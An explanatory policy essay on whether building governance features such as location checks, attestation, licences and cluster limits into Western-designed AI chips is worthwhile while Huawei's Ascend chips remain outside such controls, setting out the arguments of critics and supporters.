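# Is it worthwhile to govern only Western-designed AI chips while Chinese chips stay ungoverned?

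## What it means to govern an AI chip, and which chips are left out

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train or run AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable ones to China since 2022. Governments and researchers have since proposed building checks into the chips themselves, so that a chip can prove where it is, report how its owner uses it, or stop working when the owner breaks the rules. This approach, called hardware governance, uses features of the chip, its firmware or its low-level software to carry out rules or check compliance with them. Most of the proposals concern chips designed by American firms, especially Nvidia. Huawei and other Chinese firms design and make their own chips, and American rules cannot put checks into those. A regime that governs only Western-designed chips is one-sided, and the dispute is over whether it is self-defeating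 or still useful.

Two parts of an AI chip matter here. The logic die, a piece of silicon packed with arithmetic units, does the computing. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside it, holds data and feeds it to the logic. Arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data, so a chip with good logic but slow memory can be poor for many jobs. Huawei's Ascend family, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, includes two chips that differ in this way. According to the research group Epoch AI, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT share the same logic, but the 950DT moves data two and a half times as fast (4 terabytes a second against 1.6). Huawei intends the 950PR for processing prompts, which is heavy on arithmetic. It keeps its scarce HBM for generating answers, because the model then has to read through its stored parameters again and again.

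Chips differ so much that a bare count is of little use, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's total processing power by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and multiply by the number of chips. An Ascend 950 has roughly half the arithmetic performance of an H100, so two of them make about one H100-equivalent. This measure ignores memory, software and the number of chips that can work together in one fast-linked system, and it gives the 950PR and the 950DT the same score. Epoch AI thinks it probably makes Huawei's chips look better than they are, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

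### Four kinds of hardware governance

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the main proposals into location checks, verifiable reports of use, licences and limits on clusters. These proposals are at very different stages of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and rates those that would most constrain a chip's owner as the least ready.

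Location verification means any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. An inspector can visit, or, more cheaply, a server at a known place can send the chip a message and time the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) lists this among the methods that could be in place within about a year. Ansari is nearly as hopeful about software versions, but thinks that strongly tamper-resistant hardware still needs research. Some location checking is already in use. Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company tracks its own AI chips across all its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia presented its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, as optional in December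 2025, but announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Maggie Eastland and Ian King of Bloomberg reported the wider compliance overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the time of the announcement, the tool covered a little over 100,000 chips, equal to about 1% of the roughly ten million that Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia's sales in 2025 and production in 2026.

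Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or use. The chip holds a private key that its owner cannot read, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. Nvidia's recent chips do this routinely. According to Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence, a small program on the server collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings, the chip signs them, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This checks the chip's configuration, but a regulator would more often want to know what the chip has done, such as how many operations it performed and whether they were used to train a model. Nvidia's program already sends utilisation and power figures to the owner's dashboard, and the H100 has counters for its operations.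 But engineers designed those counters for debugging, as Ansari notes, and anyone with firmware access can reach them. A meter that a regulator could trust even if the chip's owner did not cooperate is still being researched.

A chip with a renewable licence keeps working only while someone keeps authorising it. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence made of signed data that permits a set amount of computing. A meter on the chip counts the amount down, and at zero the chip slows or stops until the owner obtains a new licence. The chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, which prevents forgery. Each licence names one chip and has a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last, which prevents copying and reuse. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of such locks across the chip, so that defeating one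 gains an attacker little. Ansari estimates that ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. These designs remain proposals, and Ansari lists off-switches among the ideas that are plausible but lack a working prototype. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, through which customers pay to unlock functions of an Intel processor.

Lawmakers are no further along with licences than engineers are. Reuters reported in 2025 that Congressman Bill Foster wanted rules to stop improperly licensed chips from booting up. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the draft Chip Security Act avoided language suggesting mandatory kill switches and left performance throttling to later study. In a statement quoted by PC Guide, Nvidia assures customers that its chips contain no kill switches.

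Limits on use restrict what a working, licensed chip may do. They usually target clusters, because training the largest models takes many thousands of chips that exchange data at great speed. One design would tie a fixed group of chips together and slow the traffic to anything outside the group. A US government request for comment mentioned a limit of less than 1 gigabyte a second. Another design would cap the number of partners each chip can exchange data with, and only a regulator could raise the cap. O'Gara and colleagues point out that supposedly separate groups could get round both limits by each training on part of the data and passing only averaged results to one another through a few tampered chips. Methods for training over slow connections are also improving, which makes it easier to train large models despite such limits. Chips with these limits do not exist, and Ansari rates them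 as speculative.

### Why the rules reach Nvidia and not Huawei

All of these features require the cooperation of the firm that designs the chip, because the designer decides what goes on the silicon, signs the firmware and arranges for the secret keys to be installed during manufacture. A government that wants the features must therefore have leverage over designers.

The United States has a means of control over Western-designed chips (those designed by firms in the United States or an allied country, wherever they are made). The supply chain runs through very few companies. O'Gara and colleagues name Nvidia for design, Taiwan's TSMC for manufacture, and the Dutch firm ASML among the makers of the machines that chip factories need. American law applies to Nvidia, and to Google and the other large American firms that design chips for their own data centres. A rule can also easily single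 out high-end data-centre AI chips and leave nearly all other electronics alone, because those chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

None of this holds for Ascend. Huawei designs the chips in China, and SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, makes a growing part of the logic. Chinese suppliers, chiefly CXMT, are also taking over the memory. This independence is recent and incomplete. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix, and in Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its stockpiles of foreign parts in 2026. American export controls on memory and chipmaking machines still limit how many Ascends Huawei can make, but they don't let Washington write Huawei's firmware. Only Huawei could add a location check to an Ascend, and only Beijing could order it to do so.

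Many Western-designed chips also lack the features or do not use them. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation on Nvidia's two newest generations but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, although the H100 is capable of attestation, as Ansari describes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects older chips to keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of such chips grows as long as the features are delayed, so they particularly value methods that a software update could add to chips already in use. Even new chips belong in this group if they are smuggled, because Fleet Intelligence is a program that the data centre operator installs, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. A missing report can at best alert an investigator who knows that the chip should be reporting. Stopping the smuggler from using the chip would require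 the kind of feature that *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends, one that is always on, resists tampering, and prevents the chip from working unless it securely attests to its location.

### Exported chips only, or all Western-designed chips

A one-sided regime comes in two versions, and arguments about one often fail for the other. The narrower version, which American legislation has followed so far, requires features only on chips that go abroad. An amendment that the House Rules Committee posted in June 2026 would require a security mechanism on covered chips that are "exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred to or within a foreign country". The Chip Security Act has nearly the same wording, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reported that Congress was still negotiating over it in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. Nvidia's own requirement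 for neoclouds also applies only outside the United States. No report is required for a chip that goes straight from the factory to a data centre in Texas.

The wider version would put the features on every new Western-designed chip, including chips that aren't exported. *The Closing Window* comes close to this when it suggests that governments require location mechanisms on new AI chips generally. The hardware may hardly differ between the two versions, since Nvidia offers attestation across whole generations of chips and has no obvious reason to design a separate product for export. The versions differ in who must use the features. The narrower version leaves an American company that trains its models at home as free as before, so it cannot hold that company to any safety rule and can hardly slow it down, while the wider version could do both.

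### Four aims, four measures of coverage

Coverage is the share of the relevant computing power that sits on governed chips. People often disagree about whether a one-sided regime is nearly complete or has large gaps because they want it for different purposes, and so measure coverage against different totals.

If the aim is to stop diversion, the movement of exported chips to a buyer or country that the export rules forbid, then coverage is the share of controlled Western-designed chips outside the United States that carry a working check. Ascend chips are not counted, because China makes them and nobody needs to smuggle them in, though a good supply of them may make smuggling matter less. Older chips lower coverage, as do newer chips whose operators have not signed up. The technical standard is also comparatively undemanding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled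 Guarantees* (2025) observes that a country can enforce its own export controls with a mechanism that is not internationally trustworthy, and Avellar argues that a check which smugglers can sometimes evade is still worth having if it raises their costs.

A second aim is to bind the Western frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time. Coverage is then measured as a share of the computing power these companies use, whether they own it or rent it. Export-only rules would cover almost none of the computing power of a developer whose data centres are all in the United States. Even a domestic rule would leave a gap if it applied only to Nvidia, because Google has its own chips. Huawei's Ascend chips matter only if a Western developer starts renting them. This aim also calls for different chip features. A regulator can find an American data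 centre without help from the chips inside it, so it would want usage reporting or licensing, which are less ready than location checks.

Some supporters look instead to a future agreement between the United States and China. For them, the relevant share is the proportion of chips that the parties could bring under checks they both trust by the time they sign, and it has to include Ascends. Under the measures described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the parties would track chips from the factory onwards, evaluate each other's designs, test finished chips, and guard against a state that plants a backdoor during production. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that they would first have to find the factories and perhaps the older clusters, and calls the security problems of on-chip checks severe and unsolved. Time is also short.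 Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop an on-chip meter, and four more years for it to spread widely enough. A regime without Chinese chips might still shorten that wait, and Avellar recommends export checks partly as a trial of methods that an agreement could later use. The number of chips with features that governments could switch on later would therefore be a better measure of success than today's coverage.

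The most ambitious aim is to limit dangerous AI development anywhere in the world. Every AI chip matters for this aim, and governing a high percentage of them can still leave a lot of computing power ungoverned. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 put Nvidia's output at 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's at 880,000. If every one of those Nvidia chips had perfect governance features and no Huawei chip had any, about 96% of the two firms' output for the year would be covered. The remaining 4% would equal, on paper, almost nine clusters of 100,000 H100s, and in 2025 O'Gara and colleagues gave more than 100,000 H100s as a typical scale for frontier training. This doesn't mean that China would have nine frontier developers, because Huawei sells to many buyers, its chips do less in practice than on paper, and the frontier has moved on since 2025. But it does make percentage coverage a poor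 measure for this aim. A better one is the largest amount of ungoverned computing power that a single developer can assemble, compared with the amount that a dangerous model requires. That requirement keeps falling, as Ansari stresses, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing.

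## The case that one-sided governance defeats itself

Most public opposition to hardware governance comes from the companies that would have to build it and their trade associations. Few of them complain directly that Chinese chips would go ungoverned, but their objections together make the case that a one-sided regime would miss its targets, send customers to Huawei, slow American AI and expose American data centres to attack. A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest.

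### Who opposes the checks, and what they have at stake

Nvidia made its fullest objection in August 2025, when David Reber Jr., its chief security officer, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that building such controls into chips "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He was addressing both American policymakers who wanted the controls and a Chinese regulator that had recently summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips, as MLex reported in *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia could hardly sell chips in China if customers there thought Washington could switch the chips off.

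In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told journalists that export controls had been "a failure", according to a transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese chip firms "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. He valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion for the following year. Nvidia had also just taken a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier controls, as CRN reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Decries US Export Curbs*.

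In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its chief executive, John Neuffer, rejected mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips. Its vice president Isaacs (2025) told the Senate that the association represents 99% of the American chip industry by revenue. Nvidia is a member but may not share its doubts about feasibility. Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could carry out the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond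 to requests for comment.

Some critics have less at stake. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which has long opposed backdoors in encryption, makes all four arguments in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Hoefer, who wrote *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025), is a government relations strategist, a job close to lobbying. The think tank Chatham House sells no chips, and its paper *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes American export policy as a whole.

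Nvidia has since shifted its position. In November 2026, when it made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds, it also backed a law on remote access to chips and expressed "confidence in Congress" to decide which chips, and how many, may go to countries of concern. On 3 December Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". But he did not ask there for tighter limits on sales, and he still wanted the world's AI infrastructure to be built on American technology. He was also under pressure to cooperate, because lawmakers in both houses were questioning him about chips that may have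 reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company.

### Leakage

The leakage argument concerns who would escape the rules:

1. The developers who pose the greatest danger can get enough computing power from chips without governance features.
2. They will use those chips if the rules on governed chips get in their way.
3. A feature on a chip cannot restrain a developer who uses a different chip.
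4. Therefore, a one-sided regime cannot restrain the most dangerous developers.

The third premise is close to a truism, but the first two are empirical. Huang has argued for both. He said on an earnings call that American policy assumed China could not make AI chips, and that this assumption was "clearly wrong", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales but China sanctions take a multibillion dollar toll*. He told the journalists in May 2025 that Chinese researchers who lacked Nvidia chips would use "the second best". The argument works only if a single developer can gather enough of these second-best chips, with usable software, to do whatever makes it dangerous. Huang's later admission about smuggling counts somewhat against this, since buyers have little reason to pay smugglers if Chinese chips are good enough.

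Chatham House gives another reason to think the first premise is true or soon will be. Developers can now improve models through better algorithms as well as more computing power. The think tank cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a competitive model at a much lower cost than its American rivals, and concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". This argument is strong if danger begins at a fixed level of capability, because better methods let smaller clusters reach that level. But developers with more chips can adopt the same methods and stay ahead, so the argument is weaker if the danger comes from whoever is at the frontier.

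The argument also assumes that the most dangerous developers are Chinese, or can at least get Chinese chips. Someone who worries mainly about American frontier developers could agree with everything Huang says about Chinese manufacturing and still want the regime, because those developers use Western-designed chips.

Some serious objections to tracking are about whether a check works on the chips that have it, so they would be just as strong if Huawei installed the same check on every Ascend. Critics often say that smugglers will cheat the checks, and Hoefer expects them to route location signals through proxy networks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that a chip in Singapore might be serving Google's regional cloud or training a model for a Chinese shell company, and that its location alone would not show which.

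### Displacement

If the leakage argument is right, a one-sided regime is useless for one purpose. Displacement is a more damaging charge, because it says the regime would itself increase the supply of ungoverned chips:

1. Compulsory features make Western-designed chips less attractive to foreign buyers.
2. Many of those buyers will choose Chinese chips instead.
3. Chinese firms can make enough chips to fill the new orders.
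4. The extra sales allow those firms to make more chips, or better ones, than they otherwise would.
5. Therefore, the regime strengthens the suppliers it cannot govern and reduces its own coverage.

Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members sell chips, cloud services and AI models, gives the clearest version of this argument in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. If the bill passed, he writes, "Chinese companies would market their products as tracking-free". Flynn considers foreign governments' worries about American technology unfounded, but the argument's first premise requires only that buyers have such worries.

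All four premises are empirical, and the argument fails if any of them is false. Buyers may dislike tracking but accept it to get a faster chip, and Flynn himself grants that the American products perform better. Buyers may also distrust Beijing as much as Washington. The third premise depends on whether Huawei can make more chips. If it already sells every chip it can make, an order from Malaysia takes chips away from a Chinese customer and adds none to the world's supply. The new customer might pay more, which would give Huawei more to invest, but this will help much less if its output is limited by high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking machines that it cannot buy.

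Huang's figures on market share reflect the effects of export bans, not of governance features such as location checks. Nvidia lost ground in China while American rules barred it from selling its best chips there. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from US competition only strengthens them abroad", Huang said on an earnings call, as The Decoder reported. A location check doesn't shield Chinese chipmakers in this way, because Nvidia can still sell the chip. It might even make some exports easier to approve. To use Huang's figures as evidence that governance features would displace American chips, a critic has to show that tracking a chip would turn buyers away much as banning it does.

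### Handicap

The handicap objection is about the developers who obey the rules:

1. Governance features, or the rules they enforce, slow Western developers down.
2. Chinese developers bear no comparable cost.
3. The difference is large enough to lose the West a lead that it would otherwise have kept.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the rules prevent.
5. Therefore, the regime does more harm than good.

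The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes a version of this argument about hardware. It argues that security mechanisms would require extra components, power and processing, and that "even slightly degraded performance can have a significant impact at scale". It also expects manufacturers to divert money from research to monitoring. Neither effect need be large. If a feature used up 1% of a chip's performance, a 100-day training run would take about one day longer. A rule that made the developer wait three months for permission to start would cause a delay about ninety times as long. The first premise is therefore much easier to defend for rules on training than for circuitry, and the size of the handicap depends mostly on what a government decides to forbid or delay.

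The second premise also needs care, because Chinese developers would escape the American rules but have handicaps of their own, including the shortage of good chips that American export controls are meant to cause. The third premise depends on how the delay compares with the lead. A delay of several months could erase a short lead, but a delay of a few days cannot erase a lead of a year. Models of the race produce different results depending on how they treat that lead.

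The fourth premise is partly a value judgement. Huang told the Senate in written testimony that America "must win the global AI competition", and many supporters of hardware governance would agree. Others think a race without safety rules is dangerous whoever wins. They could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion.

### Vulnerability

Reber's statement for Nvidia is mainly about a danger that has little to do with China's chips:

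1. A control feature gives power over a chip, or information about it, to whoever commands the feature.
2. A hostile government or a criminal could gain command of it.
3. The harm they could do outweighs the good that the feature does in the right hands.
4. Therefore, Western countries should not build the feature into their chips.

Reber compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He objects partly to secrecy, writing of "secret" backdoors and controls that work without the user's knowledge. That objection does not apply to a feature that Congress requires by public law and Nvidia describes in its manuals. He also objects that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, and this applies whether or not the feature is public. His examples of what is at stake are CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles, all of which use Nvidia processors.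 Few of those machines contain the high-end data-centre chips that most governance proposals concern, but an attack on data centres could still disrupt hospitals and airports that depend on them.

An attacker's chance of success depends on the chip's design. If one secret key could shut down every chip, a single theft would be catastrophic. A chip that runs on a prepaid licence and accepts no outside commands is harder to attack. A thief who stole the issuer's key could create free licences, which would defeat the rule but wouldn't shut down anyone's chips. To do that, the attacker would also have to block the issuer's renewals until the existing licences ran out, and owners would have until then to respond. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that old chips could keep their flaws for years after the law or the design had changed. Like Reber, it cites the Clipper chip, a government-designed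 encryption chip from 1993 in which a researcher soon found a serious flaw.

This argument would also count against a worldwide regime, perhaps more heavily, since more chips would be at risk. But if only Western-designed chips were governed and China found a way to disable them, it could do so without fear that the United States would do the same to Ascend chips.

### Which objections apply to a location check

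The critics' arguments do not apply equally to light and heavy governance features. Location checks are light because they only report where a chip is and leave it running. Licences and remote disabling are heavy because they let someone other than the owner stop the chip or restrict what it does.

The vulnerability argument applies in full only to heavy features. An attacker who broke into a location system could locate chips or fake their positions, but could not turn them off. Hoefer still considers this dangerous, because the records might reveal sensitive sites. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which defends the bill, replies that a check need only confirm that a chip is within a 50-mile radius, and that chip operators already track more revealing data, such as power consumption. This answers most worries about commercial privacy, though a military user might still want an exemption.

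The objection that governance would handicap Western chips also applies mainly to features that slow chips down or restrict their use. Location verification does little of either, because answering an occasional signal takes almost no computing power and reporting a chip's position does not block any training run.

Location checks and remote disabling could both cause displacement. Whether a location check does depends on what buyers suspect. Remote disabling would give buyers a real reason to worry, because a foreign government could shut down their data centres in a dispute. Leakage is also a problem for both, but only if the aim is to restrain developers who can use Chinese chips. A check meant to find smuggled Nvidia chips still works when a Chinese company trains a model on Ascends.

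Many critics reply that light features will lead to heavy ones, and the bill gives them some reason to think so. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the Senate version would have had officials study ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips. Flynn objects to a passage about verifying workloads because he fears it would lead to reports to Washington on what customers run. Foster plans a separate bill that would require an advanced chip to have a licence before it could connect, according to Newsroom America. But these are objections to what Congress might do next, and it could require location reports without taking any of these further steps.

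Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, dropping the condition in Reber's statement that such software be optional. His objection to remote disabling still stands. It would also apply to a location check that shut the chip down if it failed to prove its location, because an attacker who could make the check fail could stop the chip.

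## The case that one-sided governance is still worth having

Supporters of one-sided governance can concede that Washington will never control Huawei's chips. They argue that Western-designed chips supply most of the world's computing power, that the developers closest to dangerous capabilities depend on those chips, and that someone has to build the governance features years before they are needed for any agreement. O'Gara and colleagues give some support to all three arguments, which don't depend on one another.

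### Most of the world's computing power

The United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15%, according to *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety campaign page for the bill. Those shares are based on where the machines are located. Counting by who designed the chips would strengthen the case for one-sided governance further, because the Center also says that China relies on the West for over 90% of its AI computing power. If both figures are right, chips that don't rely on the West supply less than 2% of the world total. Huawei chips with logic from TSMC and Huawei's recent growth would both add to the ungoverned share. The Center puts Huawei's output at only 200,000 chips a year, but Epoch AI expects several times as many in 2026.

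Reaching such a high share would take few negotiations. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that a small number of allied countries hold the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips. If they agreed, every cutting-edge chip could have the features. CNAS named Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as the governments the US government most needed to consult.

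How much good one-sided governance would do depends on the danger. Some harms, such as fraud or cyberattacks by ordinary paying customers, grow roughly with the amount of AI in use, and rules that reached nearly all chips could greatly reduce them. But those rules would offer little protection against a single forbidden training run, which needs only one large cluster. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *The Closing Window*, thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few states that refuse to let others track their chips, though it is hard to imagine that working on China.

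Governed chips could also operate inside China if American firms sold them there. The think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimated in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that American licensing policy would allow sales equivalent to 900,000 Nvidia H200 chips, or about two years of Chinese production. But Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence, and Congress is close to barring sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. A ban leaves China with less computing power, but a larger share of it is ungoverned. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that good monitoring could reduce the need for such bans, though they admit that governments might want extremely high confidence before lifting any.

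### The developers nearest to dangerous capabilities

World totals matter less if only a few companies can build a dangerous model first. O'Gara and colleagues want hardware rules to concentrate on those companies. They consider this more practical than regulating startups and academics, and also more desirable, because systems with unprecedented dangerous capabilities come from a handful of developers that each spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Their three examples of frontier systems, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, are all Western.

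Chinese developers have also relied on Western-designed chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips. The count includes only models whose training hardware is known. If anything, this probably overstates the Chinese chips' share, since a developer using smuggled Nvidia chips has more reason to hide its hardware than one using Huawei's Ascend chips. But the data end in early 2025, and Huawei now makes more and better chips. The rules also don't reach developers through Nvidia chips that are old or smuggled.

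It matters who trains a frontier model first, because others may then get similar capabilities with far fewer chips. Barnett notes that such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its developer can easily copy the finished model, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. If the model leaked, a small cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips might be enough to run it. Followers can also train their own models on a leader's outputs, a technique called distillation, which Ansari says can produce comparable capabilities with much less computing power. So a rule that stopped a Western developer from training a dangerous model, or made it guard the model better, would also limit what people could do with ungoverned chips.

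This advantage may not last long. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years at the slow end, or about 28 at the fast end. Rules on the leading developers could therefore delay a dangerous model, perhaps long enough to prepare defences or negotiate, but could not prevent one indefinitely.

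The rules might also ease competition among Western companies. O'Gara and colleagues describe how organisations that suspect their competitors of breaking the rules feel pressure to race ahead. If OpenAI and Google could each verify that the other was keeping to a safety rule, both would have less reason to cut corners, whatever happened in China. But this requires a rule that applies inside the United States, and the Chip Security Act covers only exports.

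### Building before an agreement

The third argument is about lead time, and it would hold even if one-sided rules achieved nothing today. Ansari cites a CNAS timescale on which work begun in January 2027 would produce new chips between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and those chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments that waited for an agreement before starting this work would have to enforce the agreement for years without the chips.

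Governments could still enforce an agreement without trusted chip features, but enforcement would be more intrusive or disruptive. Barnett describes a regime that would prohibit very large training runs but let people go on using existing models. That requires telling the two activities apart without exposing everything a data centre does. If governments did not trust the monitoring, they might have to open all their workloads to inspection or, as a last resort, switch chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Switching chips off would avoid the risks of new AI but also give up the economic benefits of existing AI. Trusted features would make an agreement less burdensome to keep and perhaps easier to sign.

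The opportunity to do this may also not last. Ansari argues that hardware rules are practical because chip manufacturing is concentrated, but that this concentration is eroding over about the same time as the features would take to develop. Barnett adds that nobody knows how far hardware can spread before it is too late, so governments might recognise that point only after passing it. O'Gara and colleagues conclude more modestly that researchers should create tools that governments can later choose whether to use.

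This argument justifies early work more clearly than it justifies any particular feature. Putting checks on Nvidia's chips would not put them on Huawei's, but a published and tested design would give Chinese engineers something to examine or copy. Deciding who controls the features is harder. Ansari rates remote disabling as politically speculative because many states would refuse to give one authority the power to shut down their chips. Researchers have suggested requiring several governments to consent, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. Preparing for an agreement is therefore a good reason to develop meters and seals that reveal tampering, but a poor reason to build an off-switch that only Washington can use.

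### Cheap features only

Many supporters of location checks want little else from the hardware. CNAS recommended in 2025 that chip designers add location checks in software, and that the Commerce Department make foreign buyers prove periodically that their chips are not in China. It estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Location checks would help investigators learn which chips had gone missing and which exporters had handled them. According to IAPS's *Compute Policy*, the institute has a design that works on existing chips and protects their owners' privacy. The idea also has conservative support. Dorsey (2026) called for location verification as standard practice in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation.

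Congress has almost settled on this position. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, and Faisal reports that he was the last lawmaker who had to agree. The requirement may be very light. Rehman explains that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of any signal from the chip. Rehman objects that the audits would not have to be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

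The Center for AI Safety argues that location checks would help American firms sell more chips abroad. Without them, it says, officials must either restrict exports broadly, which sends buyers to Chinese suppliers, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes an incentive for buyers to accept security features. Countries where diversion is a particular worry would get a smaller basic allowance of chips, and could import more only if the US government had certified the additional chips as highly secure. Buyers who disliked the security features could refuse them and accept fewer chips. This would test foreign demand more fairly than a universal mandate, because buyers' choices would show how much they objected to the features.

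Using only cheap features avoids most of the handicap and vulnerability objections, but it gives up the means to limit what a Western developer trains. The checks might not even be good enough for a later agreement. Barnett insists on location checks that are always on, because a check that the owner can disable provides no evidence about a chip that has stopped responding.

### Build now, switch on when China reciprocates

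A more ambitious compromise is to build meters, licences and limits into new Western-designed chips but leave them inactive until China accepts equivalent checks on its own chips. CNAS suggests something close to this, saying that features "need not be used immediately" once governments have required them. But CNAS wanted the features ready for any new threat, and did not make their use conditional on Chinese reciprocity.

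The condition is attractive because Western developers would lose almost no speed while they waited, and American negotiators could offer to activate limits at home if China did the same. If the chips lacked these features, the negotiators could only offer to start building them in.

Still, an inactive lock would worry foreign buyers and security experts much as an active one would. Inactive features would also go without the practical testing that CNAS considered essential. CNAS proposed introducing the features gradually, starting with early operating licences in the firmware of exported chips, then hardware that reveals tampering, and eventually hardware that resists it. Engineers could run trials with volunteers, but volunteers have little reason to attack the system as a smuggler would.

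Barnett's demand for checks that are always on applies to location, so it doesn't rule out this compromise. A chip could report its location from the first day while its limits on training stayed inactive. Governments would then know where the governed chips were when an agreement began, which would be much harder to work out afterwards.

Beijing would also have to want the exchange. In July 2026 it denounced the Chip Security Act and two other bills, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). That is discouraging, but the other two bills would deny China chips and chipmaking equipment, and a government can reject such measures and still consider checks that bind both sides.

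### Only a two-sided regime

The strictest position is that hardware limits are worthwhile only if China has them too. Barnett comes closest to this view, arguing that a state risks falling behind its rivals if it alone slows its AI development, and that lasting restraint of almost any kind therefore requires international verification. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, reaches a related conclusion from the perspective of countries that own few advanced chips. Gomes argues that hardware governance will probably need a multilateral body for AI, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

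But a government can still act while it holds out for a two-sided limit on training. Barnett would have governments find existing stocks of chips, put location checks on new ones, and steer small buyers towards renting from large data centres that are easier to track. They would use export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep production concentrated. They would also require domestic developers to report their models' capabilities, their safety incidents and their hardware, and would give whistleblowers legal protection. Governments would fund research into monitoring that can withstand attacks by states, while the United States and China began to exchange information about the locations of their major data centres.

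Several of these measures are one-sided, and one is a chip feature. Barnett objects specifically to prolonged one-sided restraint. Someone who opposed even a location check until China reciprocated would need a further argument, perhaps about foreign buyers or security. Barnett therefore agrees on a good deal with the people who want only cheap features. They disagree mainly about how strong the checks should be and whether to prepare for limits on training. The table lists the points that divide supporters of a one-sided regime from those who reject it or would wait.

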